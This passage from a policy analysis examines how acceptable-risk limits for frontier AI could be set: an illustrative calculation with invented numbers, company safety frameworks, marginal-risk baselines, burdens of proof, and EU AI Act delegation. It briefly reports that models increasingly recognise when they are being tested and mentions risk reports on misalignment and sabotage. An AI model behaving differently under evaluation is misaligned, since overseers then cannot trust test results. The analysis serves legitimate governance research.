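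Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or the regulator, either of which could have a veto. A company could also keep a capability threshold that seems too lax, either because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability has large benefits. The first reason is reasonable, but the second is harder to defend because it lets whoever sets the capability threshold reopen the trade-off the limit was meant to settle.

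Setting the limit means deciding how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. That is a good reason to prefer regulators to companies, as Koessler and colleagues do. But a regulator that wrote its own limit would have goal independence, so the central bank model also needs the legislature to give the regulator the number, or at least a range. Copying a number from another industry would not avoid the choice, because the annual risk that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

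A regulator could impose the risk limit and let companies choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards. It would then have to check their risk estimates, and perhaps make its own. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. Companies and governments would also have to share information, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on hostile groups.

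### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a legislature adopts the earlier illustrative limit of one in 10,000 a year for each model. Every number in this example is invented.

The regulator's experts study a scenario in which a small group uses a model to make and release a known pathogen. They set the capability threshold at the ability to guide people with a basic science degree through the whole process. They estimate that a model with this ability and no safeguards would add a = 0.01 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, a hundred times the limit. For simplicity, they assume that a model without this ability adds nothing.

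A company now wants to release a new model. Before any tests, the experts put the chance that it has the ability at p = 0.1. Their test misses the ability in a share m = 0.2 of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm for a share f = 0.1 of those that lack it. If they could test 1,000 such models, they would expect these results:

| | Test finds the ability | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
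| Has the ability | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Lacks the ability | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The company's model passes. Of the 830 models that would pass, 20 have the ability anyway, so the chance that this one does is

q = pm ÷ (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)) = 0.02 ÷ 0.83 = 0.024

Passing the test lowers the estimated risk from 10 in 10,000 a year to q × a, or 2.4 in 10,000, which is still well over the limit. The regulator could refuse the release, ask for a better test or require safeguards. Suppose the company blocks dangerous requests and checks the identity of users who want help with advanced biology, and the experts judge that this removes 60 percent of the remaining risk. That leaves 0.96 in 10,000, so the regulator allows the release, though removing only 58 percent would have left the risk just over the limit.

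If the test had found the ability, the chance that the model really had it would have been 80 in 170, or 47 percent, and the risk would have been 47 in 10,000. The safeguards would then have had to remove about 98 percent of that risk. The evaluation result therefore determines whether the company needs fairly ordinary safeguards or almost perfect ones.

In this example, the legislature supplied one number and the experts supplied the other five (p, m, f, a and the 60 percent). A different value for any of those five could have reversed the decision. Testers can estimate m and f by running the test on models whose abilities they already know, but the value of a is mostly a matter of judgement.

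### What companies have done since 2024

When Koessler and colleagues wrote their proposal at the research centre GovAI, three companies had published policies with capability thresholds. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The middle of the chain, from capability thresholds to safeguards, has therefore spread widely, but the companies have not published the risk limit that was supposed to come before it.

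Anthropic has moved further from such a limit. In 2023 it committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) it still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company never gave that level as a number, but the standard did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

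The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

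This reasoning may be sound for a single company, but it is also a good argument for a limit that binds every company. Anthropic partly agrees. It says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties would also have to choose how much risk to allow, unless a legislature told them.

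Anthropic also revised its capability thresholds in April, May and July 2026. The July revision, which concerned AI that speeds up AI research, clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed at a constant pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define. Three revisions in about four months are a good reason to keep such details out of statutes. But without a stated limit on risk, outsiders cannot tell whether a revision corrected a poor definition or allowed more risk.

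### How three companies decide what is acceptable

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow much the same steps as Koessler and colleagues. Google DeepMind identifies risks, assesses the model without safeguards, adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from biological and similar weapons, and from loss of control. Both companies will deploy a model only if the remaining risk is "acceptable", but neither says what probability of harm it would accept.

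| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the framework addresses | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Severe" harm, and lesser but "significant" harm |
| A threshold for biological weapons | Significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree make and use them | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
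| Who accepts the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, with advice from a safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |

California's legislature has had some influence on the top row, where OpenAI's figures match the severity line in SB 53. But OpenAI's older, voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic likewise deals with the statutory definition in a separate document. The law has thus added a severity line to the companies' compliance documents without replacing the lines they chose themselves.

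The companies also choose their own baselines for marginal risk, which differ but are at least fixed. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

When deciding whether to accept a risk, however, the companies allow themselves to consider their rivals' models. Google DeepMind may take into account that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it might release even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but if the argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term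 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, which should make it easier to notice if the whole industry becomes more dangerous.

Google DeepMind treats a model as acceptable if it has not reached any of the company's capability levels. In the invented example, however, a model that passed the test was still at more than twice the limit, because the test sometimes misses the ability. To guard against this, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its most serious capability levels, and OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Both practices reduce the chance of missing a dangerous model but cause more false alarms. The right safety margin depends on how much risk one is willing to accept, so a company that has not stated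 its tolerance has no clear way to choose a margin.

Some technical recommendations include an explicit trade-off between safety and progress. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends a moderate level of security against theft. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but argues that society could adapt and that higher security would probably not be worth the harm to innovation. That may be right, but the people who would suffer the cyberattacks had no part in the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes security that is tighter than in earlier versions. It also criticizes the company for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when its internal teams disagree.

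A capability threshold can still force a company to give up training time and computing power. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber ability covers a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August 2026, the company had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which was also a reaction to a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first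 model to meet the threshold.

OpenAI had written the threshold, judged the evidence and chosen the safeguards itself. Its August statement gives no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with or without those safeguards, so an outsider can see that the company took costly precautions but not whether they were enough. The company also concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework.

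### How the frameworks score

The most detailed comparison of these policies comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary) on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria counted equally.

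| Group of criteria | Highest score | Median | Score for combining every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8 percent. Overall scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues concede that a young industry could hardly be expected to meet it. They also scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little does badly, and one that sets its thresholds far too high can do well. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for its 2025 policy, which has since been rewritten.

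In the detailed scores, ten of the twelve companies received at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But none reached 25 percent for defining the risk tolerance they apply in that decision, and most scored below 10. No company gave a convincing argument in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk within its tolerance, which is what the invented example calculates.

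Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated tolerance would make it obvious when a company weakens its standards. They report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Readers could notice the change only because xAI had published the draft.

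Nearly every company scored 0 percent for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it draws on outside research and information from industry forums. These sources provide expertise but do not represent the people who bear the risk. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, consulted the public about their safety goals.

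## How technical choices change the risk that is accepted

Even if a legislature wrote a limit on AI risk into law, the experts who apply the limit could change how much risk people face. In the invented example of a model that might help make a biological weapon, the limit was one in 10,000 a year. The model passed its test, safeguards removed 60 percent of the remaining risk, and the regulator approved it at 0.96 in 10,000. In the table, those safeguards stay the same and one of the experts' other inputs changes at a time.

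| What changes | Yearly risk with 60% safeguards | Safeguards needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 in 10,000 | 59% |
| The test misses 40% of dangerous models, up from 20% | 1.9 in 10,000 | 79% |
| The test raises false alarms for 30% of harmless models, up from 10% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 68% |
| Before testing, the chance that the model has the ability is 30%, up from 10% | 3.5 in 10,000 | 89% |
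| A dangerous model without safeguards adds 0.02 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, up from 0.01 | 1.9 in 10,000 | 80% |

If the regulator uses the first row when the fourth is correct, it approves the model and reports that the risk is within the limit, while the public bears three and a half times as much risk as the law allows. The chance before testing has the largest effect here, and the experts have little evidence for it beyond how earlier models turned out. A regulator that wanted to approve a useful model could therefore do so without lying, by settling on 10 percent where a more cautious regulator would have said 30.

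### How hard the testers look

A test's miss rate depends partly on how hard testers try to draw out, or "elicit", an ability by rewording requests, giving the model tools or training it further on the task. Suppose each round of elicitation finds the ability in half of the dangerous models that earlier rounds missed, and false alarms stay at 10 percent. With the same safeguards, a model that passes one round poses a risk of 2.3 in 10,000. The risk drops to 1.2 in 10,000 after two rounds and falls below the limit only after three, when it reaches 0.6. Each round also costs money and delays the model's benefits, so whoever decides when to stop testing is deciding how much risk to accept. Real rounds reduce the risk less than this, because later rounds tend to miss the same things as earlier ones.

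Companies make this choice very differently. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for explaining how it elicits abilities, but gave five of the twelve companies zero because their policies gave no sign that the companies knew testers should match what a real attacker could do. Naver, a South Korean company, promises new tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored 10 percent or less for how often they test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks also differ in the gap developers leave between a worrying test result and the threshold itself.

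Anthropic once required a full reassessment after six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. It used calendar time because it could not measure how much the new methods added, according to the policy text quoted in *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to these frameworks. Six months is a reasonable guess, but a breakthrough in the second month would leave an outdated, overly reassuring result in force for another four. More effort at elicitation may not be enough either, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

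### A baseline that moves

The example measured the model's added risk against a world without comparable AI. If the regulator instead includes models already on sale in the baseline, and finds that they give attackers 60 percent of the same help, the new model's own contribution falls from 0.01 to 0.004. The model that passed its test would then have an added risk of 0.96 in 10,000 without safeguards, the same number the regulator reported before with safeguards in place.

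*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first kind of baseline "pre-AI" and the second "post-AI". It found that developers don't consistently say which one they use. A post-AI baseline lets the total risk build up unnoticed, as resetting the baseline every January would.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to their competitors' models when assessing risk. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, on the condition that its safeguards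 stay stronger than the other developer's. That condition prevents safeguards from collapsing completely, but it still lets the least careful company roughly determine the minimum level.

A decent argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one more model has drawbacks and protects hardly anyone. But Williams and colleagues point out that this works for misuse only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using two models together. Companies also have to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, when they struggle to judge their own. The argument hardly applies to accidents, which become more likely as more people use poorly protected models.

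Relative standards are less troubling where a new system replaces an old one. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. *MARIA* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system, since they often cannot measure the absolute risk of either. When a railway replaces an old signalling system, it removes the old system's risk. But developers usually release a new AI model while earlier ones are still in use, so the earlier models' risk remains, and nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download.

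The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would apply its strictest measures to open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures to those well below them. This saves effort on models that add little to what existing models can do. But a model with a dangerous ability that would need intensive testing if released today might need only a simplified check if released in two years, because other companies had moved ahead. The ability would be just as dangerous to the public unless defences had improved in the meantime.

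When the total risk is high, each company's marginal risk can look small because the others are so dangerous. In a discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. Another objected, giving the example of three developers with independent 80 percent chances. If those are chances of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one developer does so is 99.2 percent. Without one of them it is still 96 percent, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

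### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on whether somebody has to show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Suppose the experts in the example are unsure how much an unprotected dangerous model would add to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Their best estimate is 0.01, but anything from 0.003 to 0.03 seems possible. Three regulators could then apply the same limit of one in 10,000 and reach different decisions. A regulator that may act only if even the low estimate exceeds the limit would require no safeguards. One that uses the best estimate would require safeguards that remove 59 percent of the risk, and one that uses the high estimate would require safeguards that remove 87 percent.

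Anthropic took a cautious approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections although, as Williams and colleagues recount, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Four months later, Google DeepMind took a less cautious approach by making one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research harder to trigger. The threshold had applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research, but the later wording quoted in *Silent Revision* covers only a model that "has been used" that way. A convincing test could have triggered the old threshold, but the new one requires the acceleration to have happened already. The same revision dropped the example of a doubling in speed, which makes it less clear how much acceleration counts.

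A single threshold can contain two standards of proof. Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, AI progress counts as dramatically faster only if it is double both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Once progress meets that demanding standard, it only has to be "plausible" that automated research is largely responsible, which is much easier to show. A law could combine strict and lenient standards in the same way, but few legislators would notice if an expert body later swapped them.

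The standard also affects the words companies use to describe risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on Webull, the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support the old rating, but it chose the higher one because it had become less certain. The new rating therefore partly reflects a decision to require more evidence before calling a risk very low. That decision seems wise, but a legislature comparing the two reports might conclude that the estimated danger itself had risen by a definite amount.

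People who would lose from a finding have a reason to keep doubting it. GovAI notes that Anthropic gave this as one justification for rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A public regulator's staff might feel similar pressure, even with no product to sell, if a finding would anger a minister or take a popular service off the market.

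### One model, one company or everyone

The legislature's limit applies to each model, so the total risk grows with the number of models. If five companies each release two models like the one in the example, and attackers do not just switch between them, the ten together add a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

| The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to | Total yearly risk allowed | Safeguards each model needs |
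|---|---|---|
| Each model | 10 in 10,000 | 59% |
| Each company | 5 in 10,000 | 80% |
| All models together | 1 in 10,000 | 96% |

Other industries have usually chosen a limit per unit. Ziosi and colleagues note that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, that limit would permit one such failure a decade, and if traffic doubled, it would permit two. Passengers may accept this because more flights bring more benefits, and each flight endangers mainly the people on it and below it. But a catastrophe caused by AI could kill people who never used the models.

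A limit per model can also lead to arguments about what counts as one model. If a company sold a general model and three specialised versions of it, counting them as four models instead of one would allow four times the risk. Limits per company avoid that problem. Anthropic's risk reports already cover all its public models and the more worrying internal ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a danger that a limit on released products would not cover.

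A company's safeguard may not cover all of its users. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. For the next eleven months, the filters were off for chats with its contractors, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A risk estimate that assumed the filters were working in every conversation would have been too low.

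A limit for society as a whole comes closest to what people presumably care about, but it is by far the hardest to run. If nine models have used up the allowance, the regulator must refuse a tenth, make the others add safeguards, or remove one of them because it judges the tenth more valuable. The regulator would then be deciding who may do business, which, like choosing the limit, is not a technical task. Foreign and freely downloadable models would also use up some of the allowance without the regulator's approval. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and leave open how to combine them.

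### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid making value judgements in their work. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical matter, so he concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called *inductive risk*.

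Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let whoever makes the decision weigh the consequences. The same finding may be used in many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. On this view, testers would report a 2.4 percent chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and somebody else would decide whether that is too high.

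Rudner had anticipated this answer. By his argument, a scientist who reports a probability of 2.4 percent is accepting another hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that number. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices made long before the final report. Pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and counting them as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. Someone testing an AI model faces the same problem when the model gives a recipe that is nearly right.

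Gregor Betz defended the older ideal in 2013, arguing that scientists can avoid these judgements by hedging their findings until nobody could reasonably doubt them. They can give ranges, say that something is possible, or state what follows if an assumption holds. For example, an expert can say that if a dangerous model adds between 0.003 and 0.03, the risk is between 0.3 and 2.9 in 10,000, without taking a position on how much evidence is enough.

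Betz's advice works well for a body that only advises, but a regulator has to approve or refuse a model, and a range that includes the limit doesn't determine which. Jeffrey's division of labour could still help if politicians supplied a rule for deciding, such as using the top of the range. Douglas's objection would remain, however, because experts would still choose what to include in the range. A range wide enough to satisfy everybody might also lead the regulator to refuse almost every model. The replies therefore offer a way to move much of the judgement from experts to politicians, but not all of it.

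### Giving choices back to politicians

A regulator could publish the risk tolerance that its decisions imply. Suppose it decides not to require a safeguard that would cost $10 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 in 10,000. That decision implies that preventing one catastrophe is worth less than $200 billion. Legislators might find that figure much too low, and they could say so without understanding the tests. Trade panels sometimes reason this way when they infer how much risk a country tolerates from the measures it takes. However, the calculation relies on the regulator's own estimates. If the regulator underestimates what the safeguard would achieve, the implied tolerance will look stricter than it is.

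Reporting results under several assumptions would show how much the estimated risk depends on them. A model may look safe at a risk of 0.96 in 10,000, but less so if the regulator must also report that the risk would be 6.4 in 10,000 if the test missed 40 percent of dangerous models and the model had a 30 percent chance of being dangerous before testing. Anthropic's August 2026 report gives both the absolute and the marginal risk, a practice thezvi welcomes in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. But a long table of results lets ministers pick the one that suits them. To prevent this, a law would have to name in advance the assumptions on which the decision will be based, and treat results under other assumptions as information.

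Politicians could also set the burden of proof. A statute might let the regulator approve a model only if it is 90 percent confident that the risk is below the limit. This would tighten the limit. In the example, the best estimate would have to be about one in 30,000 for the high estimate to fall below the limit. Experts would still have some influence over the result, because most of the uncertainty comes from judgement, and a confident expert will give a narrower range than a less confident one.

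Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, suggest sorting models into tiers by expected harm and specifying the safeguards for each tier in advance. A regulator would then find it harder to choose a convenient safeguard after seeing a test result, although it could still influence which tier a model falls into.

The most direct remedy is to return specific, named choices to the legislature. The baseline, the burden of proof and the unit to which the limit applies are good candidates, because they determine what "one in 10,000" means. So is the amount of computing power above which the rules apply to a model. The miss rate of a test is a poor candidate, because it is a fact about the test, however hard to measure, and members of parliament have no special knowledge of it. If they voted on it, their votes would probably depend on whether they wanted the model.

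Because legislatures are slow, a minister could change a named choice by order, with Parliament able to reject the order within, say, 30 days. Companies would lobby for looser terms, as they would lobby the regulator, but their lobbying would be limited to a few published items. Fixing the unit alone would give legislators a good deal of control. In the example, the choice of unit changed the total risk allowed by a factor of ten, while the largest change in any single estimate raised it less than fourfold.

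## Who decides what under the EU AI Act

European Union legislators have already made one of these choices themselves, by writing into law the amount of computing power above which a model faces the strictest rules. The AI Act, published in July 2024, covers many uses of AI, but its strictest rules for developers of general-purpose models apply to models "with systemic risk", such as the most capable language models. The elected European Parliament passed the Act jointly with the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office.

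| Decision | Who makes it | Can Parliament or the Council block it? |
|---|---|---|
| What systemic risk is, and what developers must do about it | Parliament and the Council, in the Act | Yes, because both must agree to any change |
| The computing threshold | Parliament and the Council set it, and the Commission can change it | Yes, either can |
| Whether a particular model poses systemic risk | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from scientific advisers | No |
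| Which risks developers should always assess | Independent experts who led the drafting of a voluntary code | No |
| How much risk is acceptable | Each developer, unless the Commission challenges it | No |
| Which tests and safeguards to use | Each developer, unless the Commission challenges it | No |
| Whether a developer has broken the rules | The Commission, with an appeal to the EU courts | No |

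### A definition without a number

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to models with "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The legislators therefore named both parts of a risk threshold but set a figure for neither, whereas California's SB 53 sets one for severity.

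High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model could drop out of the category when better ones appear, even though it could still do as much harm as before.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the legislators added a presumption. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A common approximation is

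training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ and falls just above. The second model is hardly more dangerous than the first, but a developer can work out in advance which side of the threshold it will be on. It must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

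A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold may argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, but must base that argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of users and the model's access to tools (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

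A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model belongs in the category or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate or designate the model, but it does not have to. The panel has less power than the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose members set the interest rate themselves.

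### Who may move the threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a *delegated act*, a binding measure that amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. *Article 51* requires it to do so when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes a change necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art".

Those developments can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. If better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations to keep covering equally dangerous models. But if leading developers have meanwhile begun to use 10²⁷ operations, the Commission might raise the threshold to 10²⁶ to single out only the most advanced models. Its 2024 explanation of the rules favours the second aim, since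 it describes updates as a way to keep singling out those models. Raising the threshold would free many models from the duties on systemic risk, though they would be no safer than before.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold. Even if the threshold stays the same, more models exceed it as developers use more computing power.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to let the Commission use delegated acts to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. In 2012, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied an earlier version of the principle to annul Council rules that let border guards on sea patrols stop ships and hand over the people on board to other countries.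 The court found that such rules were essential elements, partly because they require political choices between conflicting interests, which the legislature must make.

This is close to Debelle and Fischer's reason for keeping the goal political, but the distinction between goals and means has legal force in the EU, where a court can annul a measure that violates it. Parliament and the Council treated the computing threshold as non-essential when they let the Commission change it. A court would probably accept that view for small updates, because the Act states their purpose, but a tenfold increase would be easier to challenge.

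Parliament and the Council also kept a veto. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. They first granted this power for five years, until August 2029, and it renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

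This veto is hard to use. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, and Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720 votes, however many attend. Neither can amend the act, so a member who thinks 10²⁶ is too high but 3 × 10²⁵ is reasonable can only accept or reject the whole measure. Still, the Commission has to publish a number and defend it before two political bodies, which a British Chancellor does not have to do when setting the inflation target.

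The Commission's guidelines are subject to no such veto. They do not bind the courts, but companies plan around them. For example, the Act does not state how much computing power makes a model "general-purpose". In July 2025 the Commission suggested 10²³ operations as an indicative threshold for models that can generate text, images or video. It also suggested that a company modifying someone else's model should take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

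### Why there is no independent AI agency

Unlike a central bank, the AI Office is not independent of the executive. It is part of the Commission, whose members are politicians nominated by the national governments, and it sits in a department that also promotes European AI. In November 2026, the board on which member states coordinate their work on the Act discussed AI for small companies and a coming industrial strategy alongside enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

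An independent agency would face a legal obstacle from a 1958 court ruling. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal by charging steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill and won. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not discretion so wide that it amounted to making economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to those bodies.

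The Court of Justice applied this principle less strictly in 2014. The EU had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the power to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Britain argued that ESMA had too much discretion, but the court disagreed because the law set precise conditions. ESMA could act only if a threat to the markets or to financial stability had effects across borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary.

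An AI agency could probably receive similar powers on similar terms. A law might let it suspend a model that adds more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack killing more than 50 people, measured against a fixed baseline. A power to suspend any model whose risk the agency considers unacceptable would be much harder to defend, because the agency would choose the policy as well as apply it. EU law therefore gives legislators a reason to define precisely the powers of any agency they create. The European Central Bank can choose its own inflation target because the treaties gave it that freedom. Giving an AI agency the same freedom would require a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify.

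### The experts who wrote the Code

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves the details to a code of practice and, eventually, to technical standards.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they stressed that the Code is voluntary. Most large developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

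*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) settles several questions that are not purely technical. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, so the baseline moves as new models are released. This is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free model. But if one careless developer made a dangerous model available for download, slightly weaker models would become exempt.

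The Commission and the member states' board assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025; neither Parliament nor the Council voted on it. At the time, the Commission could also have made the Code valid throughout the EU by approving it through an *implementing act*, a measure on which a committee of national officials votes. The legislators removed this option in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reasoning that formal approval was not strictly necessary because the Code has limited legal effect. The Commission now publishes its assessment instead, after taking the board's opinion into account. This is simpler, but national governments lose a chance to vote on how the Code treats acceptable risk.

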